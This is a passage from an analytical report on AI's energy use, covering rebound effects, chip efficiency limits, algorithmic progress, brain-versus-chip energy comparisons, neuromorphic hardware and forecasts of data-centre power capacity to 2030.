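| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | Falls to about a third |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.18 | 15 times as many | Rises 1.5-fold |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | Rises 3.2-fold |

Any e above 0 means some rebound, and an e above 1 means the Jevons paradox. According to the figures for 2025, energy use per task fell tenfold while total energy use rose 1.5-fold, which implies e = 1 + log10(1.5), or about 1.18.

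That number is only an illustration, because elasticity should measure the response to efficiency alone, and much else changed in 2025. Suppose the number of users would have tripled anyway, because the models had improved and more people had heard of them. Then only the remaining fivefold rise in tasks is a response to efficiency, and e is log10(5), or about 0.7. In that case efficiency halved AI's electricity use compared with what it would otherwise have been, and there was no Jevons paradox. But cheaper computing also helps companies offer free chatbots, which attract users, so some of the tripling was probably part of the rebound, though one year of data isn't enough to tell how much.

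Better software should cause a much larger rebound than better chips, at least while power is easy to get, because people respond to prices and electricity is a small part of the price of AI. Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. A chip that cost the same but used half the power would lower the total by less than 5%, which gives customers little reason to use more AI. An algorithm that needs half as many operations saves chips as well as power, so it could cut the cost by nearly half.

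Recent writing on AI mostly argues for a strong rebound without measuring one. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, cites Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) for the view that market pressure drives the rebound, as companies put what they save into larger markets and new demand. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that even if hardware became 10 times and software 1,000 times as efficient, companies would probably apply the gains to deeper reasoning and wider use. It names elastic demand as a condition for a rebound, but nobody has established how elastic the demand is.

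*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates how customers respond to cheaper AI. Halving the price more than doubles the number of tokens they use, partly because they switch to more elaborate workflows. The paper calls this an empirical validation of the Jevons paradox, but the simulation's equations determine how its customers respond. The result is also about token use, not energy use. If a breakthrough halved the energy per token as well as the price, total energy use would rise only if token use more than doubled.

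### How much better conventional chips can get

Nearly all of today's chips use CMOS, a technology for building digital circuits from silicon transistors. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become by adding up the two main uses of energy in an arithmetic operation.

Part of the energy used in each operation goes to switching transistors. This energy equals the heat from each switch multiplied by the number of switches. The estimate puts the heat per switch one or two orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, because a transistor working near the limit would make too many errors. It also assumes that an operation on 4-bit numbers needs between 30 and 3,000 switches.

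The other use of energy is charging the wires that carry signals around the chip. The amount depends on the wires' length and number, their capacitance (how much charge a length of wire holds at a given voltage), and the square of the voltage. Shorter wires and lower voltages would reduce it, but circuits stop working reliably below a certain voltage. Capacitance has barely changed in more than a decade.

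Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and repeatedly drew values from these ranges. The middle of the resulting distribution, converted to 16-bit operations, is about 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of an H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

Chips improving by 40% a year would reach the limit of a 207-fold gain in 16 years, around 2039 counting from the paper's date. At 30% a year, they would reach it around 2043. If the limit were a 40-fold gain, they would reach it around 2034 at the faster rate. If it were 1,000-fold, they would reach it about 2049 at the slower rate.

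The estimate covers only conventional designs, so it excludes chips that compute inside their memory, chips that send signals as light, and reversible circuits. Some of these are close to market. The IEA says that optical links between racks are entering production and expects links between chips from about 2027 or 2028, although it considers their effect on total energy use uncertain. Using numbers with fewer bits would also save energy where a model can tolerate the loss of precision. Ho and colleagues assume that an operation's energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit operation would need a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one.

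### If power stopped growing

Compute equals power times performance per watt, so if AI's power supply stopped growing, compute could still grow as fast as chips' performance per watt improves, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Better algorithms would add to that. Anson Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. Together, better chips and algorithms would multiply effective compute by about 4.2 a year (1.4 × 3) on the same power, or by 3.9 if chips improved by only 30% a year.

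The factor of 1.4 applies only if companies keep replacing their chips. In the long run, a company that keeps each chip for five years still gets the full 40% a year, because every new chip is far more efficient than the one it replaces. Growth would be slower in the first years. If the company's power use had been growing by 50% a year, most of its chips would be nearly new, and only about 8% of its capacity would be due for retirement in the first year. Its compute would grow by about 12%. To reach 40%, it would have to replace more than a quarter of its capacity that year and scrap chips that still worked. Scarce power would make early replacement more attractive, since an old chip uses power that could run a more efficient one, but the company would need the money and a supply of new chips.

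The factor for algorithms is much less certain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithms cut the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.55 times a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, can account for a gain of less than 100-fold in small training runs between 2012 and 2023, or at most 1.52 times a year. Aigazine's *AI training compute efficiency is growing up to 10x per year*, a secondary source, gives higher estimates of 3 to 8 times a year from Ho and others (2025) and about 10 times a year from Scher (2025), though Scher's figure has very wide error bars.

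| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth of effective compute on fixed power |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 1 | 1.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | At most 1.52 | At most 2.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, matching GPT-2 | 2.55 | 3.6 |
| Ho and others (2024) | 2.83 | 4.0 |
| Ho and others (2025) | 3 to 8 | 4.2 to 11 |
| Scher (2025) | About 10 | About 14 |

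Even 4.2-fold annual growth in effective compute would be a marked slowdown. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better algorithms add a threefold gain each year, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a common simplification, then 4.2-fold growth would mean progress at a little over half the recent pace, and 2.1-fold growth would mean just over a quarter.

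A cap on the industry's total power might not slow the largest models immediately, because it doesn't limit any single training run. Ritchie cites a figure of 0.31 TWh for training Grok 4, a leading 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That was 0.2% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used that year. The energy for the largest run could double six times and still be only about 13% of that total. The company training the model would have to take that power from its users or from other research, so a cap might at first lead to higher prices and tighter usage limits while the best models kept improving.

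### Whether algorithms would keep improving

Treating chips and algorithms as separate factors hides the possibility that much of the measured progress in algorithms depends on growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing modern improvements from a small language model one at a time. Individually, most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. The changes they tested included the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Together, all the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

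They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the LSTM to an early transformer. Better balancing of model size against the amount of training text gave another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues can account for.

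A larger training run therefore gets more out of an algorithm that researchers already have. In studies that track progress over time, this gain can look like new discoveries, because training runs grew about fourfold a year over the same period. On a fixed power supply, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and this part of the progress would slow too. However, the large numbers are extrapolated a long way from the experiment, whose transformers had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Leading models have many thousands of times more.

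The GPT-2 figure, however, is some evidence that not all progress depends on ever larger training runs. The target stays at the level of a 2019 model, and the 700-fold gain came while the run needed to reach it shrank.

Researchers may still need growing compute to discover better algorithms, because they test ideas by training models. According to Ostrovsky, AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by two members of their group, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), on what happens if experiments and research skill are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. In that case, even very capable AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

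Those who expect AI to speed up its own development reply that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this effect would have to be. In their model better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress feeds itself if a 1% rise in the efficiency of algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, with the number of human researchers and the amount of compute held fixed. Two effects add up to that response:

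**effect of past discoveries + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1**

The effect of past discoveries alone is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because people make the easy discoveries first. For progress to sustain itself, AI's contribution to research has to make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI companies say these tools help their engineers. They conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but that the figure has been rising and could soon pass the threshold.

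Their condition is stricter than a limit on power, because better chips would still add some compute each year under a power limit. But AI researchers use compute too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. On a fixed supply, those agents would compete for power with experiments, training and paying customers. An acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI rapidly getting better at making training more efficient but improving much more slowly at other work.

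## Brains and brain-like hardware

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single leading AI chip draws 700 watts or more. Zhu and Zhu use similar figures to argue that today's silicon is very inefficient. But comparing their efficiency also requires knowing how much work the brain and the chip each do.

### Operations per joule

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

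- **The mechanistic method** adds up the computing needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- **The functional method** starts from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole.
- **The limit method** uses the brain's energy budget and the Landauer limit to set an upper bound.
- **The communication method** starts from how much information the brain's parts send each other.

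Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which suggests that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and he sees less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. Physics gives a similar ceiling, since the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at room temperature.

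An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second on 700 watts. If the brain does equivalent work on 20 watts, it is 35 times as efficient. The leading rack of AI chips that van Berkel described in 2026 performs about 4.2 × 10^12 operations per joule, three times as many as an H100, which reduces the brain's advantage to 12. (If the rack's figure assumes shorter numbers than the H100's, the real improvement is smaller.)

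| Estimate of the brain's work | Operations per joule | Compared with an H100 | Compared with the 2026 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end (10^13 per second) | 5 × 10^11 | 0.35 times | 0.12 times |
| Carlsmith, middle (10^15) | 5 × 10^13 | 35 times | 12 times |
| Carlsmith, high end (10^17) | 5 × 10^15 | 3,500 times | 1,200 times |
| Takahashi (10^16 on 10 watts) | 10^15 | 700 times | 240 times |
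| Olin-Ammentorp, 10^14 synapses | 3.5 × 10^12 | 2.5 times | 0.8 times |
| Olin-Ammentorp, 10^15 synapses | 3.5 × 10^13 | 25 times | 8 times |

The last two rows come from *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired engineering. Olin-Ammentorp counts each signal that crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as one operation. An average neuron fires 0.7 times a second, so 10^14 synapses carry 7 × 10^13 signals a second. Most of the 170 AI chips and systems in a survey he used fall below even his lower estimate for the brain, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers match or exceed it.

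The brain may be thousands of times as efficient as a chip, or somewhat less efficient. Most of the uncertainty is about the brain. Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to match a brain, which may be more than is necessary. A cleverer program might need far fewer operations, and the brain would then count as doing less work per joule. He adds that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates, and that a real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

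Conventional chips could become more energy-efficient than the brain, on the middle estimate of the brain's computing speed. They would need to be 35 times as efficient as an H100 to match it, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate of their limit is about 207 times. If their efficiency improves by 40% a year, they would match the brain around 2034. But if the brain does the equivalent of 10^17 operations a second, its efficiency would be far above that limit.

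### The energy for a finished job

Comparing the energy that brains and computers use for the same task avoids having to count operations inside a brain. Olin-Ammentorp starts with speech. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Twelve open language models running on H100 or newer B200 chips used less energy per word.

The benchmark Olin-Ammentorp used counts only the energy of the GPUs. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, gives a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for a short chatbot answer, including the rest of the server and the building's overhead. Such an answer is 250 to 500 tokens long. At Olin-Ammentorp's two tokens per word, that is about 5 to 10 joules per word, roughly what a brain uses.

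The brain's advantage in energy use is larger for harder requests. Bahi estimates that a reasoning model uses 4.7 watt-hours per answer, enough to run a brain for 14 minutes. A coding agent uses 150 watt-hours per task, enough to run a brain for seven and a half hours. The reasoning figure could be wrong by a large factor, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study, and the estimates range from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours.

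Comparisons per word or per answer also ignore quality. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) measured the energy that five open models used on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing reports, planning schedules and drawing up accounts. Human experts had recorded how long the same tasks took them. An AI judge compared the model's work with the expert's without knowing which was the model's. If the model's work was at least as good, the model got credit for the expert's hours minus its own running time. If it was worse, the model got no credit, but its energy use still counted.

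The strongest model, GLM 5.2, used 0.430 megajoules (MJ) per task and saved an average of 1.64 expert hours, so it used 0.26 MJ per hour saved. That is 3.6 times the 0.072 MJ a brain uses in an hour. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, saved about two-thirds as much time but used about 0.09 MJ per hour saved, not far above the brain's figure.

Energy use varies a lot with the type of work and the hardware. GLM 5.2 needed about 0.13 MJ per hour saved in architecture and engineering, but 0.67 MJ in legal work. Running another model on eight H100s instead of one took 3.24 times the energy and finished only 22% sooner, with output worth nearly the same.

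The comparison with unaided experts also favors AI. When the experts used AI themselves, they worked faster and GLM 5.2 matched them about half as often. Its time saved per joule fell by 65%, so saving an hour took about 0.75 MJ. Zeinali and colleagues leave out cooling, training and the time a person would spend checking the results. Human reviewers agreed with their AI judge in only 23 of 32 cases.

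### Bodies, lifestyles and upbringing

A brain can't work without a body, which draws about 100 watts, including the brain. People also use energy for homes, transport and everything they buy. Humanity uses 633 exajoules a year, an average of about 2,400 watts per person, and an American uses roughly 9,000 watts.

| What counts as the person's energy | Power | Energy in one hour | GLM 5.2's 0.26 MJ in comparison |
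|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 0.072 MJ | 3.6 times as much |
| Whole body | 100 W | 0.36 MJ | About three-quarters |
| All energy use, world average | 2,400 W | 8.6 MJ | About 1/33 |
| All energy use, American | 9,000 W | 32 MJ | About 1/120 |

Either people or AI can look more efficient if the comparison counts more of the other's energy use. Most of the 9,000 watts an American uses has nothing to do with writing a report. A comparable figure for AI would have to include the energy used by chip factories, buildings and the staff who run them.

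A person also keeps eating when a machine takes over their work. If GLM 5.2 does an hour of someone's job, the world uses another 0.26 MJ and saves almost none of the 0.36 MJ that the person's body needs. Replacing the person saves energy only if they would otherwise have used extra energy to do the job, for example by driving to an office. The table's efficiency comparison therefore can't show that replacing people would free up energy.

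Asked about AI's electricity use at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied: "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." He said a person needs about 20 years of food before getting smart, and also relies on knowledge gained by the 100 billion people who have ever lived. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he proposed comparing the energy a person uses to answer a question with the energy used by an AI model that has already been trained. By that measure, Altman said, AI has "probably" caught up.

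He is probably right about short answers. An answer that uses 0.34 watt-hours takes as much energy as a brain uses in a minute or a whole body in 12 seconds, and many questions take a person longer than that to answer. It's less clear whether he is right about reasoning models and agents.

Comparing AI training to a person's upbringing is harder to defend if it means one model against one person. A person using 100 watts consumes about 17.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. Astral Codex Ten gives 50 gigawatt-hours for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which is as much as about 2,900 people use in that time. The 310 gigawatt-hours that Ritchie cites for Grok 4 equals the use of nearly 18,000 people.

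But millions of people can use one model. The energy used in a person's upbringing comes to about 0.8 MJ per hour when spread over 80,000 hours of work in a lifetime. Grok 4's training would use the same amount per hour of work once the model had done 1.4 billion hours of useful work, or 14 hours for each of 100 million users. A popular model could reach that, though one that its developer soon replaces might not. The experiments and abandoned models that preceded it would add to the energy used.

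Including human evolution in an energy comparison doesn't favor AI, because language models learn from what people have written. If a person's total includes the energy used by the ancestors who worked out science, the model's total should include it too. Takahashi and Hayashi make the related point that a comparison of efficiency is misleading if it leaves out resources prepared beforehand.

Most of Altman's critics objected to the comparison itself rather than to his arithmetic. Gizmodo describes an icy reception online. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, wrote that he didn't want to see technology equated with human beings. The objection is reasonable even if every figure is right. Parents don't feed a child in order to get answers to questions,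 so the food isn't a production input that a society should try to reduce.

### How brains save energy

Neurons are silent most of the time. According to Olin-Ammentorp, a typical neuron has about 6,000 synapses and receives around 4,200 signals a second, yet it fires only once every 1.4 seconds. The signals that encourage firing and those that discourage it nearly cancel out. Firing takes considerable energy, so doing it rarely saves a lot.

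Brains also work with low precision. The strength of a synapse carries about 4.7 bits of information, whereas engineers long used 32 bits to store each weight, the number that sets how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Synapses are also noisy, since each one releases its chemical signals only with some probability.

A synapse both stores its strength and applies it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch stored values. A GPU keeps most of a model's weights in separate memory chips and has to move them to the processor to use them. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's storage at 59 to 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times the memory of the largest system in his survey.

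Finally, neurons are slow and run at low voltage. They fire at most about a thousand times a second, while a chip's clock ticks billions of times. The voltage across a resting neuron's membrane is 60 to 70 millivolts, around a tenth of what a modern chip uses. Charging a wire to a tenth of the voltage takes a hundredth of the energy.

These features fit the idea that the difficulty of getting food shaped the brain, which uses a fifth of the body's power. Neurons also adjust to restore a steady level of activity after their inputs change, which limits their energy use. But the evidence is indirect, because sparse firing has benefits besides saving energy. Artificial networks also tend to have many inactive neurons, which engineers encourage because they improve training. Balance between excitation and inhibition also helps prevent seizures. Energy was probably one of several pressures on the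 brain's design.

### Why GPUs need a crowd

GPUs can compete with the brain per word only because they serve many users at once. A chip can load a model's weights once and apply them to a whole batch of requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token for a batch of b requests as:

**E(b) = (m × b + k) ÷ b = m + k ÷ b**

Here k is the energy for loading the weights, which the whole batch shares, and m is the energy for each request's own calculations.

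For example, take a model with ten billion 8-bit weights, or 10 gigabytes, on an H100 that reads 3.3 terabytes a second. Loading the weights takes 3 milliseconds, which at 700 watts uses about 2.1 joules. The calculations for one token, at two operations per weight, need only about 0.014 joules. A single user therefore pays 2.1 joules per token, while each of 100 users pays about 0.035. (Real chips don't draw full power all the time, and larger batches bring costs of their own, including a longer wait for each token.)

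A brain uses little energy even though it works on only one stream of experience. A robot or a private assistant on a phone also handles a single stream, so it cannot save energy by batching requests from many users. Brain-like hardware therefore has its best chance outside data centres. AI's electricity use is growing fastest inside data centres, but batching has already removed much of the waste that brain-like hardware would eliminate there.

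The brain also does better at learning. People can use new information at once, whereas developers usually train a model first and then run it with fixed weights. Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy used in 25 years of human life with the energy needed to train a model with ten billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. He argues that no known algorithm can update only the relevant parts of a large model the way a brain seems to.

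### Chips and cells modelled on brains

Neuromorphic chips copy some of these features. Intel's Loihi 2 has many cores, each with its own memory, that send each other spikes. SpiNNaker2, which grew out of research in Manchester and Dresden, links many small processors that simulate neurons in software. IBM's NorthPole places memory beside each processing core and works with low-precision numbers, but it doesn't use spikes.

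Intel and IBM have reported energy savings over GPUs, IBM on image recognition and both companies on language models far smaller than the leading ones. These results come from the chips' developers, and the savings depend heavily on the GPU setup used for comparison. In the worked example, the same GPU uses 60 times as much energy per token when serving one user as when serving 100. A neuromorphic chip that uses a tenth of the energy of a GPU serving one user could still use six times as much as a GPU in a busy data centre.

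Large models are hard to fit on designs that keep all their weights close to the processor, because the fast memory chips use for this takes up a lot of space and has almost stopped shrinking. Olin-Ammentorp notes that even the Cerebras CS-3, which uses a whole silicon wafer as one chip, may need outside memory for large models. Linking many chips together also works, but then data has to travel between them.

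Spiking language models replace many of a network's ordinary numbers with spikes, so most of its neurons are inactive at any moment. Their developers often calculate energy use by counting operations and multiplying by a standard energy figure for each. This estimates the saving on a chip that skips inactive neurons. Much of that saving may not occur on an ordinary GPU, because moving data also uses energy.

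Analogue chips do arithmetic with continuous physical quantities. In one common design, each weight is a component's electrical conductance, the input is a voltage, and the currents add up in a wire to give the answer. The weights don't have to move, but the results usually have to be converted back to digital before the next step, which takes energy. Olin-Ammentorp considers avoiding this conversion one of the best opportunities for brain-inspired hardware.

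Thermodynamic chips use electrical noise, which other chips have to suppress, to draw the random samples that some AI models need. In 2025 Extropic, an American start-up, claimed enormous energy savings for such a design. The claim is a prediction based on simulations of future hardware generating very small images.

Some researchers compute with real neurons. In 2022, a team led by the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that neurons grown on electrodes had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. The cells use very little power, but they need nutrients, a steady temperature and electronics to read their signals. A fair energy comparison would include all of that, just as one involving people would include the whole body and not only the brain.

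### Whether scarcity would make AI more like a brain

AI has already become more brain-like in some of the predicted ways. Engineers have cut weights from 32 bits to as few as 4, about the precision of a synapse, and new GPUs can skip calculations that involve zeros. By Ho and colleagues' rule, going from 32 to 4 bits cuts the energy per operation 64-fold. But companies made these changes on ordinary digital chips, and mostly because they also make AI faster and cheaper.

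Buyers have little financial reason to go further, because electricity is a small part of the price of AI. Prices also don't always reflect differences in energy use. In Zeinali and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS 120B used 68% less energy than GLM 5.2, although the two cost about the same to run and took about as long. Customers who rent hardware by the hour would see little difference in their bills.

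A shortage of power would change that. If a company can't get more than 100 megawatts for a site, a chip that does ten times as much computing per joule lets it do ten times as much business there. It would then pay far more for efficiency than it would save on electricity at the normal price. Its easiest options would still be conventional: newer GPUs, fuller batches and smaller models. Gemma 4 31B produced 56% of GLM 5.2's net value with 23% of the energy, and switching to it requires no new hardware.

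Unfamiliar chips also have to compete with decades of investment in GPUs. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe how a research idea often succeeds because it suits the machines people already have. Today's networks suit GPUs, and most AI software is written for them. GPUs also keep improving while a new chip is being developed. If their efficiency improves by 40% a year, they will be 5.4 times as efficient in five years. A chip that is ten times as efficient as today's GPUs but takes five years to reach the market would then be less than twice as efficient as the GPUs it competes with.

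Olin-Ammentorp, who works in the field, says brain-inspired research should not compete on operations per joule, because the chip industry is already improving that measure so fast. He would rather it focused on dense memory, learning during use and analogue signals. Energy scarcity would very probably push AI towards greater efficiency, but it would favour brain-like designs only where these beat the alternatives, which seems more likely in robots and portable devices than in data centres.

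More efficient AI wouldn't necessarily leave more energy for people. The world's human brains together draw about 160 GW, roughly five times the 30 GW capacity of AI's chips and supporting equipment at the end of 2025. That capacity could run 1.5 billion machines that each used as little power as a brain, and their owners would have a strong incentive to build more. If AI's power use kept doubling every three years, a one-time 35-fold gain in efficiency would delay reaching any given limit by about 15 years.

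Whether brain-like hardware would leave people better off depends on how demand for AI changes. If the amount of AI work levelled off, the hardware's efficiency would shrink data centres to a minor load on the grid, and households would have little reason to fight over their power use. If greater efficiency instead led to much more AI use, known as the rebound effect, AI could use as much power as before while doing far more work. Competition for electricity could also ease while competition for jobs grew, because a machine that did a person's work on 20 watts would use little power and be very hard for that person to undercut.

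## Forecasts and site records of electricity supply

Even where energy is plentiful, AI growth can slow if utilities can't connect data centres as fast as companies want to build them. Power shortages have already delayed many projects in the United States, which has most of the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks. But the size of the largest site has kept growing at least as fast as before.

### A forecast from 2024

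In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether the compute used to train leading models could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The researchers estimated the largest run that each of four possible constraints would allow that year.

| Constraint | What could run short | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
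|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity for a network of US data centres | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | Factory capacity for packaging chips and making their memory | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | Text, images, video and audio to learn from | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Time for calculations that must follow one another | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power was likely to be the first limit, followed by chips.

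They based their estimate of the run's power needs on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts (MW). The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. However, they expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more days. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

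They assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one training run, or about 8 GW.

The margin over 6 GW is small, and the full range for supply is 2 to 45 GW. The range is wide because AI's supply is calculated as the capacity left over after other uses. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, about 12 GW would remain for AI, and at 30% more than 130 GW would remain.

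Two of the assumptions about demand now look wrong, and correcting them moves the estimate in opposite directions. Epoch AI assumed that chips would improve by 28% a year, but later found that leading AI chips improve by 40% a year. Over six years, the faster rate would cut the power needed to about 3 GW. Epoch AI has also become less confident that training runs will keep getting longer, because companies don't want to wait while better methods appear. If runs lengthen by only 10% a year, the estimate rises again to a little over 5 GW.

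AI capacity has grown much faster than the researchers assumed. Their growth path starts at 3 GW in North America at the end of 2023 and implies about 6.5 GW two years later. Based on chips sold, Epoch AI put the world's AI capacity at 30 GW by then. If the United States had half of that, US capacity was already 15 GW, half of what the study allowed for 2030. Differences in method may explain some of the gap.

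### Later forecasts for 2030

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, published *Scaling Intelligence*. They divided the expected growth in training compute by the expected growth in chip efficiency and in the length of training runs. By this estimate, the power needed for the largest run would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year and reach 4 to 16 GW in 2030. They also judged that total AI capacity could plausibly exceed 50 GW in the United States and 100 GW worldwide. These are mainly forecasts of demand, because they did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

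The IEA accounts for shortages in its forecasts. In April 2026 it projected that data centres of all kinds would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raised the figure to 1,000 TWh. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA expects shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to last for years, and that it lowered its outlook for data centres because of them.

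| Forecast | What it covers | Level in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Capacity for AI in the US | About 30 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | Largest single training run | 4 to 16 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | Capacity for AI in the US | Over 50 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, 2025 | Capacity for AI worldwide | Over 100 GW |
| IEA, April 2026 | Use by all data centres | 950 TWh (108 GW on average) |
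| IEA, November 2026 | Use by all data centres | 1,000 TWh (114 GW on average) |

The IEA projected in April that electricity use at AI-focused sites would triple to about 465 TWh a year, an average draw of 53 GW. If those sites used four-fifths of their capacity, roughly as they did in 2025, they would need about 66 GW of capacity, two-thirds of the level that EPRI and Epoch AI consider plausible.

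Both forecasts assume that growth slows. AI capacity would pass 100 GW in late 2027 if it doubled every year from 30 GW at the end of 2025. Growth of 27% a year would bring it to 100 GW only at the end of 2030.

Growth in AI's electricity use can slow a great deal without stopping. In 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that power shortages would restrict 40% of AI data centres by 2027, and it expected AI servers to need 500 TWh a year by then. AI-focused sites used 155 TWh in 2025, so another two years of 50% growth would bring them to only about 350 TWh by 2027. Shortages can also restrict individual sites while total use keeps rising. For growth to stop by 2030, builders would have to abandon many projects already under way. The 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite had a capacity of 17 GW in September 2026, and the IEA expects them to have about 50 GW when complete.

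### What companies have built

The capacity of those 93 sites rose tenfold in two years, or doubled about every seven months. This overstates the growth of AI as a whole, because the IEA chose new sites built for AI, many of which barely existed two years earlier. The IEA also infers their capacity from images rather than measuring the electricity they use.

The record for a single site is a simpler test of whether power is already limiting the largest sites. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, and their power needs doubled about every year. Since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months. Growth has become slightly faster, whereas a power limit should have slowed it.

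The two records also fit the trend in efficiency. Compute that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, and power that doubles every ten months grows 2.3-fold. The ratio implies that performance per watt rises by about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI found by comparing chips.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with computing equipment that could draw about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 MW. Epoch AI estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

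The sites now under construction would not keep up with the ten-month trend. Starting from New Carlisle's present capacity, the trend reaches about 3.6 GW by May 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site at that time, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, to have 2.26 GW. A larger site could still be built by then, because Epoch AI lists a site only after construction has begun, and the fastest builders can reach a gigawatt in a year.

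Some sites have also fallen behind schedule. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* named five that would probably pass 1 GW by July 2026. That forecast covered the whole facility, including cooling, which adds about 20% at the sites of the largest cloud companies and 40% at others. By November 2026, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were clearly above 1 GW, and Abilene was at or just above it. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fayetteville site ranked below Abilene's 824 MW, so both were probably still short of 1 GW. The ranking doesn't give the reasons for the delays.

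### Turbines, transformers and connections

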